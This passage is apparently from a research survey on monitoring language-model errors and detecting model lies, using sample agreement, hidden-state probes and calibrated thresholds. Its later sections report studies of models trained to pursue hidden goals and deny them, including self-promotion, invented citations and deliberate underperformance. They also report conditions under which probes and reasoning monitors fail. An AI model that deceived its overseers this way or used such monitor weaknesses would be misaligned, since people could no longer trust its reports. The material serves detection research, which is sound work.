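To test whether frequency can create such a preference, researchers continued training three models on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. Each pair had a fact in common, and the researchers varied how often it appeared with one of the two people. The more often the fact appeared with that person, the more the models favoured them when a question mentioned it. On a log-probability scale, the preference rose from 0.03 to 0.23 in a Qwen model and from 0.01 to 0.56 in a Ministral model, but only from 0.00 to 0.06 in a Llama model. This is good evidence that frequency can cause a preference, although the researchers retrained only the last four blocks of each model.

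The same idea can be used to test a single answer, by removing the most influential phrase and checking which way the model's preference shifts. If "Warner Bros. Records" led the model to the wrong answer, "Clapton", removing it should increase support for "Stewart". A right answer based on a useful clue should instead become uncertain. A detector based on this difference had an AUROC of 0.91 on questions about scientists where the model had shown knowledge of the relevant facts. The direction of the shift matters more than its size, because blanking out a key phrase shifted the preference about as much for right answers (0.50) as for wrong ones (0.45). The test also needs a plausible rival answer for comparison.

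A model can repeat a wrong answer because it has drawn a reasonable conclusion from incomplete text, and measuring its confidence won't supply the missing information. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, asked questions about texts that give familiar words a special meaning, but left out the definitions. For instance, a contract might define "Trademarks" as only the names in a particular list, and a model that sees one clause of it will apply the usual, broader meaning. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 invented questions of this kind wrong, and it repeated 93 of those errors (41%) in all ten samples at temperature 1. Adding the definition raised its accuracy from 70% to 97%.

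### An order for the checks

The sampling settings and the answer format are worth checking first, since they are easy to test and can produce the same repetition as the other causes.

1. Change the temperature. Draw new samples at temperature 1 without truncation. The confident errors of the tuned Mistral model show how much this can matter, as the rate at which samples repeated them fell from 94% at temperature 0.2 to 44% at temperature 1. The new answers needn't be better, and only 12% of the samples at temperature 1 were right. If the wrong answer still appears every time, the settings aren't the main cause.

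2. Shuffle the options, if the question has any, and check whether the content of the answer stays the same. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) calls a question "stable-wrong" if the model picks the same wrong content in every rotation. A changed answer shows that the layout matters, but it doesn't prove that the model prefers a letter. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), which uses questions with 20 options, a full shuffle changed 17.8% of Qwen3 8B's answers. Moving only the options that the model had practically ruled out still changed 15.3%.

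3. Paraphrase the question, and separately add any definition or context that it takes for granted. If the error disappears only with the added context, the original question was incomplete. If it survives both changes, a learned belief becomes more likely, provided that the model gives the same wrong answer each time. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, shows why that condition matters. It asks each question with two different sets of documents, and a Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely to fail the second version if it had failed the first. The researchers attribute this to consistent false beliefs, but a hard question could produce the same ratio with a different wrong answer each time.

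4. Compare with the base model. The useful number is the probability that the base model gives to the exact answer that the tuned model repeats. If it is 30% before tuning and 97% after, post-training has sharpened a guess. If it was already 90%, the model probably learned the error in pretraining. Running the tuned model without its chat template as well shows how much the format adds. Developers of closed models rarely provide the base version, so outsiders often have to skip this step.

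5. Switch reasoning off, keeping the same weights and sampling settings. If the wrong answers scatter, the reasoning was making them converge. If the right answer becomes common, the reasoning introduced the error. If the same wrong answer comes back every time, its source lies elsewhere.

6. Ask a second model, preferably from another developer. A different answer suggests that the error is specific to the first model. A shared error is harder to interpret. In Wu and Xiao's test, DeepSeek V4 Flash failed on 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with the 29% they would expect if the errors were independent. Ding also found that smaller GPT and Claude models choose the same wrong options more often than chance predicts. Two models may have learned the same falsehood, but they may also lack the same definition, or the answer key may be wrong. Asking the first model to review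 its own answer is a poor substitute. In the six-model study of overconfidence, P(True) was 16 percentage points higher on average when an answer appeared as the model's own than when the same answer came from the user.

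## Building an error monitor from both signals

These checks take too long to run on every answer. A system in everyday use needs a rule that a program can apply in seconds to decide whether to show the answer to the user, abstain, or send the answer to a person for review. The monitor's operator usually promises a maximum error rate, say 10%, among the answers the monitor accepts.

Suppose a monitor accepts an answer only when it is unanimous and the probe rates it as confident. In the 1,000-question table, 598 answers meet both conditions and 40 of those are wrong, so the error rate among accepted answers is 6.7%. The monitor's coverage, the share of questions whose answers it accepts, is 60%. The error rate means little without the coverage, because a monitor can reach a very low error rate by accepting almost nothing.

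### Setting the threshold

The usual method starts with a set of graded answers not used to train the probe. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, choose the loosest cut-off that keeps the error rate among accepted answers in this set at or below the promised rate. This leaves no margin for sampling error. If 50 of 500 accepted answers are wrong, the true error rate is about as likely to be above 10% as below it.

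Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, add a margin. For each of 100 candidate cut-offs, they count the accepted answers $n$ and the errors among them $k$. They then calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the error rate $U$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would turn up only 5% of the time:

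$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i}=0.05$$

The monitor uses the loosest cut-off for which $U$ is at most 10%. A cut-off that accepts 500 answers meets this limit only if at most 38 of them are wrong. One that accepts 29 meets it only if all of them are correct, and one that accepts fewer than 29 can't meet it even then.

In the invented table, agreement alone can't guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, because 80 of the 700 unanimous answers (11.4%) are wrong. A stricter cut-off isn't possible because all 700 already have the highest possible agreement. Phillips and colleagues call this kind of limit a risk floor. If the monitor also requires a confident probe reading, 40 of the 598 accepted answers are wrong and the upper bound on the error rate is 8.6%, so the guarantee holds.

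That calculation assumes that the probe's cut-off was fixed in advance. Searching for the loosest cut-off that passes creates a further problem, which Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. With a 10% error limit, each accepted right answer adds 0.1 to the allowance for errors, and each wrong one uses up 0.9. The balance rises and falls as the cut-off loosens, so a looser cut-off can pass by chance just after a stricter one fails. They construct a case where this type of search exceeds the error limit even though the graded answers and the later ones come from the same distribution. To prevent this, they start from a cut-off that was shown to be safe on separate data and loosen it only enough to accept a limited number of additional answers.

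The same problem may affect the method with the upper bound. Salem and colleagues tested it on school science questions with three small models. In each trial, they randomly split the questions in half, using one half to set the cut-off and the other to test it. The error rate should have exceeded 10% in at most 5% of trials, but it did so in 9% to 11%. They attribute this to having only about 586 questions for setting the cut-off. Searching 100 cut-offs and chance variation in the test half probably also contributed.

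### When confident errors become more common

All of these methods assume that future questions resemble the graded ones. Salem and colleagues broke this assumption by setting the cut-off on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then testing it on a mixture in which half the questions were hard. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and in 32% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

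Their definition of "hard" was partly circular because it used the same confidence score as the monitor. When they defined difficulty by another model's score instead, the guarantee still failed in 31% of trials for Qwen and 36% for Llama. Setting a separate cut-off for each difficulty level reduced both figures to 2%. Their full method, whose guarantee covers every group at once, answered only 48% of the questions with Qwen, compared with 85% for a single cut-off.

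One can treat unanimous answers as a group of this kind and set the probe's cut-off on them alone. This keeps the guarantee valid if the share of unanimous answers changes, but not if more of them are wrong. Suppose a new topic raises the number of errors among the 700 unanimous answers from 80 to 160, and the probe still flags half of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The monitor now accepts 566 answers, of which 80 are wrong, so the error rate rises from 6.7% to 14.1% with the same model settings, probe and cut-off.

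The level of agreement doesn't reveal this change, because 700 answers are still unanimous. But the share of those answers that the probe flags rises from 15% to 19%. Anyone running a monitor can track that share without grading any answers, and a sustained rise is a good reason to grade some. A stable share doesn't rule out new errors, because the probe may not detect them.

### Three designs on the same 1,000 questions

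A monitor can use agreement alone, a probe alone, or a probe applied only to unanimous answers, with all the varied ones held back. On the invented table they give these results:

| Design | Answers accepted | Errors accepted | Answers held back | Errors held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement alone | 700 | 80 (11.4%) | 300 | 180 |
| Probe alone | 718 | 76 (10.6%) | 282 | 184 |
| Probe on unanimous answers | 598 | 40 (6.7%) | 402 | 220 |

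Agreement and the probe let through different errors, although their overall results here are similar. All 80 errors that agreement accepts are on questions where the samples are unanimous. Of the 76 that the probe accepts, 36 are on questions where the samples disagree, so sampling would have caught them. The third design has the lowest error rate partly because it accepts the fewest answers. A stricter cut-off would also lower the error rate of the probe alone, so a fair comparison of real monitors requires equal coverage.

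The designs also differ in how many answers the model must generate. The probe alone needs one per question, while the other two designs need ten. Running the probe first reduces the number for the third design, because any answer the probe flags will be held back whatever the other samples contain. Only the 718 confident answers then need nine more samples each, which cuts the total from 10,000 answers to about 7,500. Stopping at the first sample that disagrees reduces the total slightly further.

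With the probe added to a monitor based on agreement, reviewers check the 102 disputed answers and find 40 errors, or one per 2.6 checks. Checking all 700 unanimous answers would find 80 errors, or one per 8.8 checks. The probe therefore makes review more than three times as efficient, but 40 errors in unanimous answers still reach users.

How far to go depends on the price of a mistake. These are the results for the four cut-offs from the earlier example, assuming that reviewers recognise every error they see:

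| Review unanimous answers with readings below | Checks | Errors found | Checks per error | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22 | 14 | 1.6 | 9.7% |
| 77% | 102 | 40 | 2.6 | 6.7% |
| 88% | 213 | 58 | 3.7 | 4.5% |
| 95% | 382 | 72 | 5.3 | 2.5% |

The averages in the fourth column understate the cost of moving to a stricter setting. Moving from 77% to 88% takes 111 more checks and finds 18 more errors, or one per 6.2 checks. Moving from 88% to 95% takes another 169 checks and finds 14 more errors, or one per 12 checks. If a check costs $5 and a missed error costs $50, more checking is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than ten checks to find each additional error, so 88% is the best of these four cut-offs.

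### Combining semantic entropy with a probe

Instead of applying one test after the other, a monitor can merge the two scores into one. Phillips and colleagues did this for four models with three to eight billion parameters, on trivia and two sets of medical and biomedical questions. Each set had 1,000 questions, of which 70% were for training, 15% for setting the cut-off and 15% for testing. They calculated semantic entropy from ten samples at temperature 1 and trained a correctness probe on the hidden state just before the answer. A logistic regression then combined the two scores. These are the AUROCs on trivia:

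| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral, 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

The Qwen results show why a probe can help. Many of the model's answers had a semantic entropy of zero, including quite a few wrong ones. The probe's risk scores for these answers varied widely and were often higher for the wrong ones. Because this probe uses the hidden state from before the answer, its scores may reflect the question rather than the particular mistake.

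Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combination generally improves on entropy-based scores. Their results for answer probability support this, since adding the probe raised the AUROC in 10 of the 12 pairings of model and question set. The support is weaker for semantic entropy, where adding the probe helped in only 5 of 12 pairings, three with Qwen and two with Gemma. With 150 test questions per set, many of the differences could be due to chance, but the drop from 0.772 to 0.628 for Ministral on medical questions is hard to explain that way.

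The way Phillips and colleagues trained the combination may explain some of the losses. They fitted the logistic regression on the same answers they had used to train the probe. The probe's readings were more accurate on those answers than they would be on new ones, so the regression would give the probe too much weight. They acknowledge this bias but consider it mild. Fitting the combination to probe readings for answers that the probe hasn't seen would avoid it.

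They also measured how closely each monitor met its target error rate. For targets from 5% to 30%, they set the cut-off on one group of answers and averaged the gap between the target and actual error rates on another. Adding the probe to semantic entropy reduced the average gap from 21.5 to 5.7 percentage points for Gemma on trivia, but increased it from 19.7 to 38.9 for Qwen on biomedical questions. Overall, adding the probe again helped in 5 of 12 cases. A monitor with a good AUROC can therefore still miss its target badly, especially when the cut-off is set using only 150 graded answers.

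Salem and colleagues had less success with a probe on its own. With a 10% error guarantee, the probe could accept only 5% of the Qwen model's answers, compared with 85% for answer probability. They attribute this to poor calibration, but a cut-off normally depends only on the order of the scores. More likely, the probe gave too many wrong answers high confidence scores.

### What hidden states add to a strong baseline

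A monitor that can read a model's hidden states can also read its text, token probabilities and samples, so the practical question is how much the hidden states add to the other three. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured this in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

They divided the other information into five blocks: which answer the model gave, its surface form (such as length), its text, the prompt, and a block of confidence signals that includes token probabilities and agreement between samples. They used one logistic regression per block to predict errors, and another to combine the five predictions into a baseline. They then added a sixth prediction, from the hidden states, and measured the change in AUROC. They fitted the combining regression to predictions for answers that the other regressions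 weren't trained on, which avoids the bias in the previous study.

In the open recall task, the models had to give the catalogue identifier for a hacking technique or a software weakness. An answer counted as wrong if it contained a nonexistent identifier. The other task used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Gain from adding them |
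|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open recall | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.002 |
| Llama, open recall | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.060 |
| Llama, multiple choice, with fuller text in the baseline | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.039 |

Hidden states alone performed best in open recall, but they also added least to the baseline there because of a ceiling effect. Qwen's baseline was already at 0.9889, so even a perfect detector could have added only 0.011. The baseline was strong because the same invented identifiers appeared in the training and test data. Predicting errors from only the identifiers the model had written gave an AUROC of 0.98.

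The last row shows how much a probe's gain depends on the baseline, so a large gain can mean that the baseline was weak. Llama usually explained its choice in a few sentences, but the first baseline included only the text of the chosen option. Adding the full response reduced the gain by about a third, so part of what the hidden states seemed to add was also available in the visible text. Removing the confidence signals raised the gain for Qwen on multiple choice from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the final AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.83.

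These gains are averages over all answers, so they don't show how much the hidden states help among unanimous ones. In the invented table, only 26% of the pairs that AUROC compares consist of two unanimous answers. An overall gain of 0.03 could therefore be a gain of about 0.12 on those pairs and none on the rest, or it could come entirely from the rest. Li and colleagues planned to break down the open recall gain by token probability, which would have come closer to measuring the gain among unanimous answers, but they had processed those probabilities incorrectly and couldn't get a valid estimate.

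### Agents that repeat their actions

An agent, a model that takes actions with tools, can be consistent in its final answer or in the steps that lead to it. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, compared these two kinds of consistency on 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents. The agents could search for documents, open one, or give a final answer. Each of four models attempted every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs.

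On average, ten runs of the same question contained between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. A model's runs ended in a correct answer 82% to 87% of the time on questions where it used at most two sequences, but only 41% to 65% of the time where it used four or more. Much of this difference comes from question difficulty. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the relation between the number of sequences and accuracy remained for three models but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

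The best measure of consistency for each model detected failures with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.78. That measure was the entropy of the final answers for three of the models and the number of action sequences for Gemini 3 Pro.

Mehta also tested a monitor that accepts an answer only if three runs out of three agree:

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy when three runs agree | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
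| Llama 3.1, 70B | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

For the first three models, about 12% of the accepted answers were still wrong. Raising the requirement to five matching runs for GPT-5 increased its accuracy only to 90.2% and lowered its coverage to 48.1%. This is again the risk floor from questions where the agent is consistent but wrong (between 5.5% and 10% of the questions, judged by action sequences). Part of it is due to grading, since about 30% of these apparent errors among the hardest questions were right answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul".

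Agreement between Gemini's final answers was nearly useless for predicting whether they were right, but its answers were right 86.5% of the time when its runs used at most two different action sequences. Its runs apparently often reached the same wrong answer by different routes. A monitor for agents should therefore record the actions as well as the answers, which requires no extra runs.

### Limits in practice

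Many commercial models don't expose their hidden states, and some don't provide token probabilities either. A monitor can still use agreement or stated confidence, but the evidence on which is better is mixed. Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence was much better than agreement on easy trivia. In Mehta's tests of three models, agreement had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.74, while stated confidence was close to guessing, at 0.48 to 0.55. Another option is to use a probe on the hidden states of an open verifier model.

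**Sampling cost.** Three runs of Mehta's agents cost between $0.03 and $0.15 per question. The cost grows with the length of the task, and on a set of software problems the average run ranged from 10 steps for GPT-5 to 82 for Gemini. Repeating a long task is also risky if it includes actions with lasting effects, such as sending an email. The first run can change the conditions for the second, which makes their agreement a less reliable measure of consistency.

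**New domains and prompts.** A cut-off set for one domain or prompt seldom works for another. When Salem and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate among the Qwen model's accepted answers rose to 20.3%, twice the promised rate. Setting a new cut-off reduced it to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. For a new set of questions, a cut-off based only on those questions required at least 50 graded answers before it could accept any of the Llama model's answers. With 100 graded answers it covered 56% of the questions, and with 500 it covered 70%. A probe may also need retraining, because on unfamiliar topics its readings can become more like a measure of output consistency, and the monitor then loses information that agreement doesn't provide.

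Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) warn in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* that a probe trained on ordinary errors may not stay reliable when someone is trying to mislead the model.

**Less visible reasoning.** Some monitors look for doubt in the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties this oversight relies on are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. If a model writes down less of its reasoning, monitors can find less doubt in the text, and hidden states become more useful to those who can access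 them.

### What a monitor's report should contain

The monitor's operator has to keep grading a random sample of accepted answers, because errors among them would otherwise go unnoticed. The sample needs to be fairly large. If the true error rate is 6.7%, a sample of 500 will support a promise that at most 10% of accepted answers are wrong about four times in five. A sample of 200 usually won't, because it can support that promise only if it contains at most 12 errors, and on average it will contain 13.

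The most important figures are the error rates within the unanimous group, since a good overall result can come entirely from catching errors that sampling would have exposed anyway. For the invented monitor, a useful report would include the following:

| Figure | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Error rate among all unanimous answers | 11.4% (80 of 700) |
| Error rate among unanimous answers that the probe flags | 39% (40 of 102) |
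| Error rate among unanimous answers that it doesn't flag | 6.7% (40 of 598), with an upper bound of 8.6% |
| AUROC of the probe on unanimous answers alone | 0.82 |
| Coverage | 60% of questions |
| Checks per error found among disputed answers | 2.6 |
| Sampling settings | Ten samples, with the temperature, truncation and grouping method |
| Source of the cut-off | Number and topics of the graded answers, and whether they were separate from the test |

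The report should also give error rates by topic, and these should be updated after any change to the model or the prompt. A topic with fewer than 29 graded answers in the accepted group can't support a separate guarantee that its error rate is at most 10%, even if all of those answers are right.

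## Telling a lie from a guess or a false belief

A lie has to contradict something the speaker believes, so a model isn't necessarily lying when it keeps repeating an answer its hidden states mark as doubtful. In the Sydney example, the probe's 40% shows at most that the model doubts Sydney, not that it believes the answer is Canberra. Cases where the output and the probe confidently contradict each other come closer to lying, but Liu and colleagues found them to be rare.

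The example is also weak evidence of lying because the question was plain and gave the model no reason to mislead. Researchers test what a model believes in much the same way, by asking a question several times, and by their standard ten answers of "Sydney" suggest that the model believes "Sydney". Calling the answer a lie requires separate evidence that the model believes another answer.

### Four explanations for the same answer

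The model could hold a false belief. It could be repeating a hardened guess, meaning an answer it had little basis for, which post-training or the sampling settings have made almost certain to come up. It could be playing a character who would say "Sydney". Or it could believe that the capital is Canberra and be lying. The table gives what each explanation predicts, where a neutral prompt is one without a persona or a reason to mislead:

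| Explanation | Answers to a neutral prompt | Token probabilities | Correctness probe | Self-judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | "Sydney" | High for "Sydney", in the base model too | Often confident, because the error resembles recall | Endorses "Sydney" |
| Hardened guess | "Sydney" (same as a false belief) | High for "Sydney", but spread over several cities in the base model | Often doubtful | Usually endorses "Sydney" (same as a false belief) |
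| Role-play | "Canberra" | High for "Sydney" only with the persona in the prompt | Depends on whether the probe follows the persona or the default assistant | Endorses "Sydney" in character and rejects it out of character |
| Lie | "Canberra" (same as role-play) | High for "Sydney" only with the incentive in the prompt (same pattern as role-play) | Doubtful, if the probe tracks belief (possible in role-play too) | Endorses "Sydney" while the incentive lasts and rejects it afterwards (same pattern as role-play) |

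A false belief and a hardened guess lead to the same answers and usually the same self-judgement. The base model's probabilities can distinguish them, and so can a probe, though less reliably. Role-play and lying can match in every column because they differ in whether the model is trying to make someone believe something false, which none of these measurements tests for. The last two columns may also overlap, since Lu found that probes can follow self-judgement instead of correctness.

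The table assumes that a neutral prompt removes the reason to lie. If that reason comes from the model's training, it may persist under every prompt, and the model could answer "Sydney" and defend that answer every time. Its answers, token probabilities and self-judgement would then look like those of a false belief, and only the hidden states might show a difference. People most want a lie detector for cases like this, which are also the hardest to test one on.

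### How researchers establish what a model believes

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, set aside intent and try to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements a model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief. The conversation may contain clear evidence, such as a tool result, that the model then contradicts. The model may give one answer under a neutral prompt and the opposite under pressure. Or its training may have required it to learn a fact. Under this definition, a knowing falsehood can be true, as when a model that believes Sydney is Australia's capital says "Canberra" to please someone.

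Evidence from training includes well-known facts, on the assumption that any competent model believes them. This assumption is sensible for building a large dataset but fails for self-consistent errors. It would count the answer "Sydney" as a lie simply because Australia's real capital is well known.

In one of their tests, they infer belief from consistency. They ask a model a multiple-choice exam question ten times under a neutral prompt and keep the question only if the model chooses the same letter every time. They treat that letter as the model's belief. They then ask again with a hint that refers to an answer key and points to a different letter. They sample this prompt up to 16 times to get one answer that follows the hint and one that doesn't, excluding answers that mention the key. This leaves between 197 and 601 questions per model.

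von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says without an incentive to lie. They check this with five samples per question at temperature 1 and discard questions that the assistant gets wrong.

### What a consistency filter lets through

These filters remove nearly all scattered guesses. A model that chose evenly among four letters would give ten matching answers about four times in a million. But a hardened guess that the model gives 97% of the time passes a ten-sample filter 74% of the time and a five-sample filter 86% of the time. A false belief passes easily, and so does a habit of choosing option B, unless someone shuffles the options.

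Discarding wrong answers removes false beliefs but leaves lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model that answers at random gets five out of five right about 3% of the time, and one that always says "no" passes the filter on half the questions in a balanced set. Few guesses probably got through in the stress test, because its questions concern basic facts such as whether the Earth is round. The bigger problem is that the model's belief now matches the truth on every remaining question. A detector can score perfectly by tracking either one, so the result doesn't show whether it would flag a sincere but wrong answer, such as "Sydney", as a lie.

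Guesses can also make up a much larger share of the supposed lies than of the original questions. Suppose that 1,000 questions pass a ten-sample filter and 100 of them are hardened guesses. Suppose also that a hint changes a firm belief in 1% of attempts and a guess in 30%. With 16 attempts, about 15% of the firm beliefs and nearly all the guesses produce the required pair of answers. That leaves about 134 firm beliefs and 100 guesses, so guesses make up about 43% of the supposed lies, compared with 10% of the original questions.

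A model that drops a guess because an answer key contradicts it may have changed its mind, as a student would. If every changed answer is labeled a lie, a perfect detector of answers that contradict the model's beliefs would have an AUROC of only about 0.79 on this mixture, assuming it can't tell the swayed guesses from honest answers. A detector that responded to the hint's influence would have an AUROC of 1.

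Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of this problem by scoring a follow-up question about whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. When the key changed the answer, a "yes" is false even if the original answer was a guess, so the label is still correct. Success on this test shows that the hidden states carry information about whether the key changed the answer, but not that the model believed what it said before.

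### Lies that researchers prompt or train

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared lies that come from a prompt with lies that come from training. The prompted lies came from 31 open models, which answered trivia questions they knew under system prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. To produce the trained lies, the researchers fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to behave in a hidden way and deny it when asked. One fine-tuned model, for example, treats the user as female but claims not to know the user's gender. They trained 13 models across seven such behaviours and kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

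They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance. These are the median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe, on the tokens of the answer | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe, on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
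| Classifier using yes/no probabilities for 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still ranked the trained lies moderately well, so much of its drop in balanced accuracy comes from a cut-off that didn't carry over. The original study of this probe reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones, but the share caught fell to 73% when Cooney and colleagues corrected how the released code set the cut-off.

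The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a system prompt gave the model the same secret about gender, which suggests that fine-tuning itself hurt the probe. The other two detectors were close to chance even with the system prompt, so they seem to generalise poorly to this style of lie, whether it comes from a prompt or from fine-tuning.

A language model that read the reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the test included only lies whose reasoning revealed the lying model's belief. Cooney and colleagues describe the underlying problem as circular, because showing that a test model is lying requires first establishing what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Test sets therefore contain only lies that some method can expose.

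They reduce the circularity by checking whether a model uses the belief in unfamiliar tasks. A French translation, for instance, may require a masculine or feminine ending to match the speaker's gender. The two gender models built on the newer Qwen version used the trained gender in 78% of such cases on average, and those built on the older version in 60%. An earlier model from another group, trained to treat users as female, assumed they were male 23% of the time. This makes it hard to tell what that model believed, and therefore whether its denials were lies.

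### The same denial, true or false

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained several kinds of probe on 163,016 transcripts. In half of these, the model contradicts something in the conversation or a well-known fact. One, the axial probe, is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. It usually scores a follow-up such as "Did you respond truthfully?" by comparing its readings after "Yes" and after "No". Their baseline is self-report, the difference between the model's own log-probabilities for the two replies.

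They tested the probe on seven of the hidden behaviours from the previous study and one of their own. Each model falsely denied its own goal and truthfully denied goals that it didn't have. The researchers removed the reasoning before scoring. The last column gives the share of lies the probe caught with a cut-off that flags at most 2% of honest denials:

| What the model hides | Axial probe, AUROC | Self-report, AUROC | Lies caught by the probe |
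|---|---|---|---|
| Steers business customers to one cloud provider | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Avoids helping with things that harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praises apparent Anthropic researchers uncritically | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself over other models | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Treats the user as male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Treats the user as female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
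| Underperforms on mathematics in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

This is some of the best evidence that hidden states can separate a lie from a true statement in the same words. A monitor that reads only the text can't tell them apart, because "I have no such goal" reads the same whether it is true or false. But self-report does better than the probe in half the rows. Models that always deny their goals still put relatively more probability on an admission when the denial is false, so much of the information is available in the logits.

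The cloud-provider model also shows that a belief can depend on context. It pursues its goal only when the system prompt identifies a business customer. When the prompt identifies a user of the free service, the model gives the same denial, but the probe flags 2% of these denials instead of 94%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona serving free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, its denial isn't a lie, even though the same model pursues the goal with business customers.

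They give a similar explanation for the probe's failure on the mathematics model, which may not believe it has its hidden goal when nothing in the conversation concerns mathematics. When they put an example of the model's hidden behaviour in the previous turn, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but the example is also evidence against the model's denial, and the probe's training data is full of similar contradictions. The AUROC may have risen because the model became aware of the goal or because the task became more like the training data. If researchers can explain a probe's failure by saying that the model didn't believe what they had assumed, the test can't measure the probe's accuracy independently of what the model believes.

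Another of their tests uses 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. All the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But a Claude model labelled the answers by whether they were true, and nobody checked what each model believed about each question, so a model that had learned a false official account as fact would count as lying.

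### Probes that follow the role or the instruction

von Klinski and colleagues wanted to know whether probes flag falsehoods that a model produces in character. They told three models to be a flat-earther, a medieval physician or one of 13 other characters, and asked each character about 100 questions on which its beliefs conflict with reality. With the ordinary assistant's answers to the same questions, this gave 8,916 responses. They count an in-character falsehood as a lie because it contradicts the default assistant's belief and can mislead a user just as badly. Under the definition used here, role-play isn't automatically a lie, but their results still show what the probes respond to.

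In the easier version of the test, false answers follow the persona prompt and true answers follow the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the harder version, both answers follow the persona prompt. A third test sets truth against obedience. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. These are AUROCs for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

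| Probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Apollo team's probe, trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Trained on true and false statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Trained on answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe from von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

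An AUROC of 0.33 means that the Did-You-Lie probe usually rated the flat-earther's false claim as more honest than the truth. The probe did well on two other tests, where the truth conflicted with the more likely answer or with a belief that the prompt gives a character, so obedience looks like the main confounder on Llama. On Gemma 4, the same probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.17 under the shared persona prompt, so some other confounder remains unidentified.

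The new probe's training data includes cases where the system prompt demands the wrong answer. Both the obedient answer and the true one appear, and each is labeled only by whether it is factually correct, so the probe can't learn to treat obedience as truth. It scored at least 0.90 on the persona tests with all three models. Its labels still mark factual truth on things the models know, so it is a correctness probe in this report's terminology. The tests don't show how it would score a false statement that the model believes.

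Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found a related ambiguity in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, where they trained 2,000 probes on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. The wording of the instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of training facts explained only 2.5%. With standard wording, the average AUROC over ten test sets was 0.69. The best single probe reached 0.72. Choosing the best of several specialised probes for each test set gave 0.80, but this is an upper limit for that collection because the choice was made after seeing the results.

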